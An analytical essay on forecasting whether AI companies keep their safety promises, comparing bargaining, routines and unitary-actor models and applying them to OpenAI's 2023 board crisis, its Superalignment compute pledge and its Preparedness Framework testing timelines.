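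Even random errors in the data can favour one model over another. Slapin simulated 150 disputes in which a procedural rule determined every outcome, then added random errors to the data. When the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points on the 100-point scale, a statistical test always identified the procedural rule as the better explanation. At 4 points it did so in 77% of the simulations, and at 8 points in fewer than 2%. The test favoured the bargaining model instead, although it was false, because that model averages the players' positions, which partly cancels the errors in them.

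*Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* (2014) disputes the conclusion, arguing that if real decisions followed the procedural model, that model would have made the most accurate predictions even with very noisy data. In *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, Franchino and Mariotto (2022) confirmed that the weighted average is accurate and robust. But a procedural model also performed well once they assumed that failing to agree would be damaging, although that model was more sensitive to errors in the data.

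Estimates of who has influence inside an AI company are probably less accurate than any in the EU data. Employees know the most, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements or favor one side in the dispute. In the invented example, misjudging the chief executive's position by 20 points would shift the forecast by 7.5 points, more than the safety team's collapse did. Even if the formula forecast AI companies' behavior accurately, that alone wouldn't prove that factions had bargained.

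Outsiders also found Bueno de Mesquita's full model hard to check. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, tried to rebuild the original version from his publications. They reproduced his results fairly well, but only after working around errors and gaps in the published descriptions. He had not released the code, which belonged to his former firm, and argued that his papers contained enough of the mathematics for others to build something close. Scholz and colleagues also found no published account of how he collected the experts' estimates. Bueno de Mesquita has since put versions of the newer model online. The simple average is the better choice for forecasting what AI companies will do because anyone can work it out by hand, though it still depends on the same guesses about people.

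### Scoring a probability

Forecasters often give probabilities, and the usual way to grade them is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

Suppose a company has published its safety report on time for four of its last five releases. A forecaster who trusts routines gives an 80% chance that the next one will be on time too. The forecast scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the report is on time, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows nothing can always score 0.25 by saying 50% every time, so an average above 0.25 over many questions is worse than uninformed guessing.

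The score also discourages forecasters from overstating their confidence. If events like this happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.16. One who says 100% will score a perfect 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.20.

A result of 37.4 from the bargaining formula means that the company will honour about 37% of the delay, not that there is a 37% chance it will honour all of it. To convert the result into a probability, a forecaster would need a record of how often companies with similar results had kept their promises in full, and a handful of cases is too few to build one. Brier scores for a few past events whose outcomes are already known would look more exact than they are, so it makes more sense to mark each model as right, wrong or making no prediction.

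### Rules for marking past cases

Each case needs a question with a date and a clear answer, such as "Will the company publish a safety report on the day it releases this model?" rather than "Does the company take safety seriously?" If the report comes out five weeks later, the answer is no, even though the company eventually kept its promise. If the company might rewrite a promise before it is due, the case needs a separate question about that, because a model could correctly predict that the company will avoid a duty but be wrong about how.

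A forecast should use only evidence that was public on the date of the question. Court documents, leaked messages and interviews that came out later can help explain what happened, but a forecaster could not have used them. This rule makes the factional model the hardest to use, since quarrels inside a company often become public only after somebody has lost. The routines model is also fairly hard to use, because few outsiders ever see a release checklist. Forecasters may have to rely on a company's record with similar promises instead.

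A model is right about a case if, applied to the evidence available at the time, it predicts what happened, and wrong if it predicts the opposite. If the evidence is too thin to support either prediction, the model makes no forecast. A case that two models both get right is no reason to prefer one of them. Making no forecast is better than making a wrong one, but a model that makes no forecast in most cases is of little use to a regulator or an employee who has to decide what to expect.

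These rules reduce hindsight bias but don't remove it. Anyone who knows that a company missed a deadline will notice a resignation a month earlier that would have seemed unimportant had the company met the deadline. The choice of cases also introduces bias. Promises that companies quietly keep attract little attention, so any set of well-known cases is likely to contain too many failures. A forecaster who always predicted failure would score well on such a set but be useless in general, as Tetlock's example of always predicting war shows.

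Hindsight most distorts forecasts from models with many adjustable inputs. Modeling the invented company's four players took twelve numbers. Someone who knew the outcome could get any forecast from about 22 to 60 by changing only the chief executive's position, and could fit almost any outcome by changing the other numbers too. The unitary-actor model leaves less room for adjustment, although an analyst can still make it fit the outcome by claiming afterward that the company had cared about its reputation all along. The routines model leaves the least room, because it depends mainly on whether a promise had an owner and a procedure.

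The factional model should therefore face a stricter test. It should get credit only if public evidence before the date showed who the main players were, what they wanted and which of them was gaining or losing power. If competition or the law was also pushing the company in the same direction, the result can't count as evidence for the factional model over the unitary-actor model. Estimates of a person's influence should also stay the same from one case to the next unless a public event justifies changing them.

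Bueno de Mesquita argues that people should test a forecasting method on outcomes nobody knew at the time of the prediction. None of the past cases can meet this standard. Achen's *Evaluating political decision-making models* (2009) nevertheless gives case studies a crucial role in evaluating theories and credits them with most of the interesting hypotheses in political science. For AI companies, case studies can at least show which model would have given a definite prediction before the outcome was known, and what evidence it would have needed.

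## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's oldest safety promise is about who controls the company. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2019 OpenAI added a commercial arm to raise money from investors, but the non-profit's board kept control of the whole organisation. Microsoft later invested billions of dollars without getting a seat on that board.

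OpenAI's board was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit if the two conflicted, and it could dismiss the chief executive. The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI. Under the bylaws, a majority of the board could remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. On 17 November 2023 the board used this power to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, and four days later it agreed to take him back.

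### From dismissal to return

OpenAI's board had six directors, so removing Altman took four votes. Altman was a director himself, as was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair. Without their votes, the other four directors all had to agree. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

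Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* from October 2025, he testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Removal became feasible after several directors left in quick succession for various reasons. When the independent directors then asked him for evidence, he wrote them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

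The board announced Altman's dismissal on a Friday, on the grounds that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman was to step down as board chair and keep his job, but he quit the same day. Three more people were leaving, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft had received little notice but said it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

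Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without him, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. The board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. He didn't know which company had approached the other first, but believed the talks ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

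On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati wanted to rehire both men. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shear soon threatened to resign as well unless the directors showed him evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America later recounted. It was also prepared to hire other OpenAI employees. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

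The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt. It went ahead after he returned.

The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a member. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

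### Safety, commerce or candour

A popular explanation is that directors who cared about safety tried to stop a chief executive who cared about growth. Such disagreements did exist. Sutskever and his allies had objected to Altman's plans to raise money for AI chips and other hardware, and some reporters traced the crisis to the new products Altman announced at a developers' conference that month.

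The board said it removed Altman over a lack of honesty, and most later evidence supports that explanation. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for a committee of the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the decision to a "breakdown in trust" and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

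That summary has limits. OpenAI did not release the full report (O'Brien and Hadero, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*). The committee also answered to a board created by the deal that brought Altman back. The summary accepts that the old board gave its true reason for firing Altman, but it does not settle whether he had misled the board.

More evidence came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. He sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, Toner said in video testimony that the board had acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single event. She said the pattern related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever gave similar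 reasons and added that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) lists creating safe AGI among the goals he meant.

But several of the alleged deceptions were about safety:

- Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
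- He did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without that committee's approval.
- Murati testified that he had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, as Futurism's *Under Oath* reports.
- The board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, Toner testified in an account by the Daily Journal.

The two explanations overlap. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive. If they can't believe what he says about safety reviews, they can't tell whether the company is neglecting safety, even if they have no objection to any particular product. This seems the best reading of the dismissal, and it is compatible with WilmerHale's finding.

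A split between a safety camp and a commercial camp fits the events much less well. If that had been the divide, the employees most worried about safety should have backed the board, but about 97% of staff signed the letter against it. Sutskever signed even though he co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and she testified that he was at times deceptive. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she still wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

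Altman disputes the central charge. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. Some of the evidence against him is also second-hand. Sutskever's memo discussed whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but he admitted in his deposition that he hadn't really known whether Altman supported one. He had believed Murati and had not checked with the others involved. Sutskever also still owned a stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial.

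Accounts also differ on how the board removed Altman. The board's announcement described "a deliberative review process", but WilmerHale found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found after two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises to him. DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

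The promise had two parts. The first, that the board could remove a chief executive, counts as missed because the directors did so but could not make the decision last. The second, that the board could put safety ahead of profit, was not yet tested because the directors were not trying to stop a product or turn down money.

### What a forecaster could have said on 17 November

On the evening of the dismissal, a forecaster trying to predict whether Altman would still be out of the job in a month would have known the board's statement, the directors' names, Microsoft's friendly response and the first few resignations. Sutskever's memo and Murati's doubts were still secret.

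The unitary-actor model predicts that Altman's dismissal would stand. An organisation that has just weighed a decision should reverse it only if its circumstances change, and Microsoft, the most important outsider, had promised to keep working with OpenAI. Explaining his return by the company's desire for money requires changing its goal halfway through, because a company with that goal would probably not have dismissed him. A deeper problem for the model, seen in Toner's exchange with the executives, is that the people running OpenAI disagreed about whether its mission required the company to survive.

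The routines model gives no clear prediction. The board followed the formal steps of a legal procedure, including naming an interim leader and starting a search for a permanent one, which suggests that the dismissal would hold. But OpenAI had never practised anything like this, and Allison expected organisations to do badly at unfamiliar tasks. The rushed process fits his view, but a forecaster couldn't have known about it that evening.

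The factional model's prediction depends mainly on how much influence the forecaster assigns to the staff. A forecaster who went by formal authority would have assigned nearly all the influence to the board and predicted that Altman would stay out. One who looked at the resignations might have predicted his return, but four departures were weak evidence of what the other employees wanted. Even Sutskever, who worked with them every day, testified that he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way", so an outsider could hardly have predicted their reaction better.

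| Model | Forecast on 17 November | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | The dismissal stands | Wrong |
| Routines | Unclear | No prediction |
| Factions | Depends on the staff's influence, which nobody outside could estimate | No prediction |

By Monday night the factional model would have predicted the outcome much better. The letter had made the staff's position public and Microsoft's offer had made their threat believable, so anyone using the model then should have expected Altman to return. Internal factions don't fully explain the outcome, because Microsoft was also an outside investor putting pressure on the company. But its offer would have had little effect if the staff had not wanted to follow Altman. The forecast would also have come only a day before the settlement, too late to be of much use.

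### Why the votes mattered so little

The board kept its formal authority throughout, and no court or shareholder forced it to give in. After Altman and Brockman lost their seats, it had four members, and when Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors could still outvote him. They could have refused to negotiate and kept Shear, or looked for someone else if he resigned.

The directors controlled a legal entity, but most of its value lay in employees who were free to leave. A board can replace one researcher who resigns, but losing 745 of 770 employees would leave it with 25 and perhaps no way to keep its products running. A forecaster who applies the bargaining formula by estimating each employee's influence separately and adding up the results will miss their collective influence, because hardly any of them could have changed the decision alone.

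Employees normally find it difficult to leave together, because someone who resigns on principle may lose a salary and valuable shares while everyone else stays. Microsoft, which already supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models, removed much of that risk by offering to hire the group. The letter reduced the risk further, because each signature made it safer for the next person to sign.

Signing a letter is easier than resigning, so the signatures don't show how many employees would really have left. They also don show why people signed. Some employees may have admired Altman, while others wanted the share sale to go through, and Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to save the company. The threat could work whatever their motives, as long as the directors believed that enough of the staff would leave.

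A threat of mass resignation works best for defending something that nearly everyone at a company wants to keep. It would be much weaker from a small safety team, whose members could all resign without stopping the next product. The events of November 2023 therefore give little reason to think that employees could force a company to keep an expensive safety promise unless most of their colleagues agreed with them.

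### The structure since 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and can appoint and remove every director of the company, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

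On paper this is stronger than the 2023 structure, because the power to stop a release is now explicit and a state official is a party to the agreement. But the Foundation's directors are the people who would have to overrule the company for the sake of the mission, and nine of the 11 are also directors of the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign site. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board.

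The Foundation also has more to lose. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports. A decision that halved the company's value would cost the charity tens of billions that it could otherwise give away, so a director could sincerely conclude that protecting the share price served the mission.

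In June 2026, OpenAI also filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In July the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, joined its boards, and the listing could come in 2027, according to Dina (2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Once the shares trade, their price will show investors' reaction to any dismissal within minutes.

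A staff revolt might now be harder to organise. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, so a letter signed by the same share of staff as in 2023 would need more than 4,300 signatures, and few employers could hire that many people at once. A board that dismissed the chief executive today might have more time to explain itself, but it would still need the people who build and run the models to stay.

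## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

Four months before the board crisis, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on making superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the research in a new Superalignment team. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with its work said it had never received anything close to the promised computing power.

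### The wording

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over the next four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then scale up its work, which would require vast amounts of compute.

The 20% applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which might include chips it had ordered but not yet received. Leike described it that way later that month on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Others understood the pledge to be larger, including Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and told listeners that OpenAI would give the project "over 20% of their computational resources". The difference between these two versions of the pledge grows as OpenAI buys more chips.

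The timing was even less clear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune magazine, cites a source who said that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured could supply 100 units of compute a year:

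| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

A team that received 2 units in the first year would be far behind on the first reading but on schedule on the third. Delay also reduces the share of OpenAI's compute needed to keep the promise. If OpenAI's total capacity doubled every year, it would have 800 units in the fourth year, and the last 14 units would be less than 2% of that.

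OpenAI named the people who would lead the research, but it didn't name anyone responsible for getting them the chips.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They all said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but senior staff routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when its requests were refused, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

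The sources were anonymous, and Kahn gives no figure for the compute the team received. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not comment. According to a summary by OODA Loop, a member of the team also told reporters that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. But that person may have been one of Kahn's sources.

Leike supported the account under his own name. He and Sutskever left in the same week, and on 17 May 2024 Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, describes his complaint as being about both the team's resources and its say over the company's work. Also on 17 May, news came out that OpenAI had dissolved the team (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI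 moved the roughly 25 people who remained on it to other jobs in the company.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and described an approach to safety that put more weight on testing models under development. OpenAI might therefore say in its defence that it had come to think other safety work was more useful. Later that month it set up a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to prepare recommendations for the board, according to Fortune (2024).

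On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and what steps it was taking to do so. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI continued to uphold it and that it had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. NDTV (2024) reported that Altman posted the same thing on 1 August, saying the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

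OpenAI was partly right about this, since the original announcement did say that many teams would contribute. But the announcement dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence and described the new team's work as an addition to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts count toward the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep and might require nothing new.

The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI hasn't missed its deadline yet. "Revised away" is the best category, because the company widened what counts as keeping the promise nearly three years before the deadline. Anyone who took the pledge to mean 20% every year would count it as missed.

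### The forecast from July 2023

A forecaster at the time could have asked whether OpenAI would set aside the promised compute within a year, with a schedule for using it. Kahn's evidence indicates that it did not. This test is stricter than the pledge, but a company that seriously intended to use so much compute would probably have made a schedule.

The unitary-actor model predicts this outcome correctly, because keeping the promise would have been expensive, no law enforced it, and outsiders had no way to measure compliance. Announcing the pledge cost OpenAI very little. A writer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in a passage that Scene Wiki reproduces, still took it as strong evidence that OpenAI cared about alignment, since the resources were worth more than a company would spend for show.

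The forecast is less certain if OpenAI was pursuing its mission. Even then, it might have held back most of the compute, because the automated researcher that would need it didn't exist yet. But it would have had less reason to keep refusing small requests.

The routines model's prediction is also right, though it rests on thin evidence. The model predicts that alignment research would keep getting roughly as much compute as before, because OpenAI had announced no procedure for giving it more. An outsider couldn't have known whether the company had such a procedure internally.

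The factional model gets this case wrong. Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a board member, and he had made superalignment his main research focus. Few teams could have had a stronger advocate. He had split with Altman before the pledge, but nobody outside OpenAI knew.

| Model | Forecast in July 2023 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | OpenAI doesn't set the compute aside | Right |
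| Routines | Alignment research gets about what it got before | Right, on thin evidence |
| Factions | Sutskever secures the compute | Wrong |

The factional model would have done better if the forecaster had tried again in December. By then Sutskever had publicly lost his board seat and largely disappeared from view. A forecaster could have concluded from this that the team would struggle to get resources, five months before Leike said so. The other two models gave no reason to expect things to get worse, because the quarterly budgets and refused requests were still secret, and the team's December paper might have suggested that all was well.

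### A missing owner or a lost battle

The failure has two plausible causes inside the company. If nobody was responsible for keeping the promise, the shortage should have started at once and stayed about the same after the board crisis. If Sutskever's defeat caused the shortage, the team should have had enough compute until November and run short afterward.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's difficulties got worse after November, while another said they had been there from the beginning. Both accounts can be true, and none of the sources claimed that the team had received its 20% even while Sutskever was on the board. The lack of anyone responsible for the pledge therefore explains why the team never got the promised share, and Sutskever's defeat helps to explain why it later had trouble getting much compute at all.

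Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. He would have needed less influence if the 20% had been a fixed line in the budget. The safety monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 is closer to a fixed budget line. It covers all tool-enabled training of the company's most capable models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

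Routines can't fully explain this, though, because senior executives knew about the requests and refused them. Kahn doesn't report how often they refused flex compute to other teams. If they turned down nearly everyone, the cause was probably a general shortage of chips, but turning down mainly Superalignment would be good evidence of a factional defeat.

### Whether departures come first

When safety researchers resign, their departure may weaken the group that wanted the promise kept, making compliance worse afterward. They may also be resigning because the leadership has already decided not to keep it. The order of events helps a forecaster tell which explanation is more likely.

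| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI makes the pledge |
| July to November 2023 | The team is already short of compute, by one source's account |
| November 2023 | Sutskever loses his board seat and stops working at OpenAI |
| November 2023 to May 2024 | The shortage gets worse, by five sources' accounts |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike resign, and OpenAI dissolves the team |
| August 2024 | OpenAI describes the pledge as covering all safety work |

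The refusals came before the resignations, so Leike's departure was a sign of the problem, not its original cause. Sutskever's influence, by contrast, had collapsed six months before he formally left, so anyone waiting for his resignation would have noticed that loss much too late.

OpenAI dissolved the team as soon as both leaders had resigned, and more people left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who had quit after losing trust in the leadership, estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on long-term risks had left by August.

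Departures can still be a useful warning when they aren't the cause, since outsiders can see a resignation but not a refused budget request. But OpenAI's exit agreements weakened this warning, because they said the company could take back shares people had already earned if they criticised it publicly. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Still, while the agreements were in force, resigning without public criticism was poor evidence that someone had left happily.

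### The teams that followed

Another OpenAI team, AGI Readiness, worked on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. It broke up in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The two events came too close together to show which led to the other. NeuronFeed reported that Rosie Campbell, a former member, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization."

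A third team, Mission Alignment, began in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, and the company confirmed this in February 2026 (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned that July, so OpenAI clearly decided to disband this team before its leader left.

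OpenAI created Mission Alignment to promote the company's mission, and the team had fewer than a third as many people as Superalignment had at the end. The Next Web and Gizmodo both describe it as the successor to Superalignment, which gives it too much credit.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research department has less power to delay a product.

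Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left soon afterward, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). They were part of a much larger turnover that included the chief revenue officer. One of Axios' sources called the wider departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, so the exits were not necessarily all protests about safety.

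The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two sides agree about most of this arrangement. They disagree about whether separate leaders for each danger still amount to a team. For a forecaster, it matters more whether any of those leaders can delay a release when the rest of the company wants to launch.

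## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework under release deadlines

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests new models for dangerous abilities before the chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision on a release. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023. Since then it has released models more often, which leaves less time for the tests and the decision.

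### From test result to decision

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, and a model that crosses either needs stronger protection.

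The cybersecurity thresholds have caused the most trouble. A model is High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

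Before a release, staff run automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them or ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough.

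The chief executive or their delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI doesn't set a minimum length for the testing, so a team can comply fully whether it tests for a week or three months.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI (2023) called its first version a "living document". The revision of April 2025 changed most of the main rules:

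| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk no higher than medium with safeguards on | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
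| When to test | Throughout training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if OpenAI expects a severe risk by then |
| A rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |

(Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.)

In 2023, OpenAI planned to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched on, and to block the release if the model scored high. It later called this approach flawed. That seems fair, since a model that refuses a tester's questions may still answer a more skilled attacker. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, which is probably better science but leaves more to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the two versions, calls the new structure more sensible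 but objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

The rival clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements, but only if that doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove that they are stronger.

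Rivals can also influence a decision through the advisory group, which considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that a rival's model affected this judgement, so the conditions on the formal clause may matter less than they seem to.

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it was still working on a framework for training. In May it had published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says some of its practices go beyond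 the law, so breaching the Preparedness Framework does not necessarily breach the Frontier Governance Framework.

### Shorter tests and late reports

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first flagship model under the Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had squeezed the safety tests into a single week to meet a May launch date, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model for several months before release. Both accounts could be true, since outsiders may have spent months testing early versions while OpenAI held off on the framework's own tests until the model was nearly finished.

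The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers now had days to examine a new model, whereas one person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient methods, including automated tests, and said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days later it published the revised framework, arguing that more frequent releases require tests that staff can run quickly and at scale.

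Automation can save a lot of time on a fixed set of questions, but it helps less when testers need to work out what a new model can do. Without figures for how many flaws testers found in a week and in six months, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the shorter tests missed.

The reports are easier to check, because both the model and its system card, OpenAI's name for the safety report, have public dates:

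| Release | Date | System card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Same day |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day |

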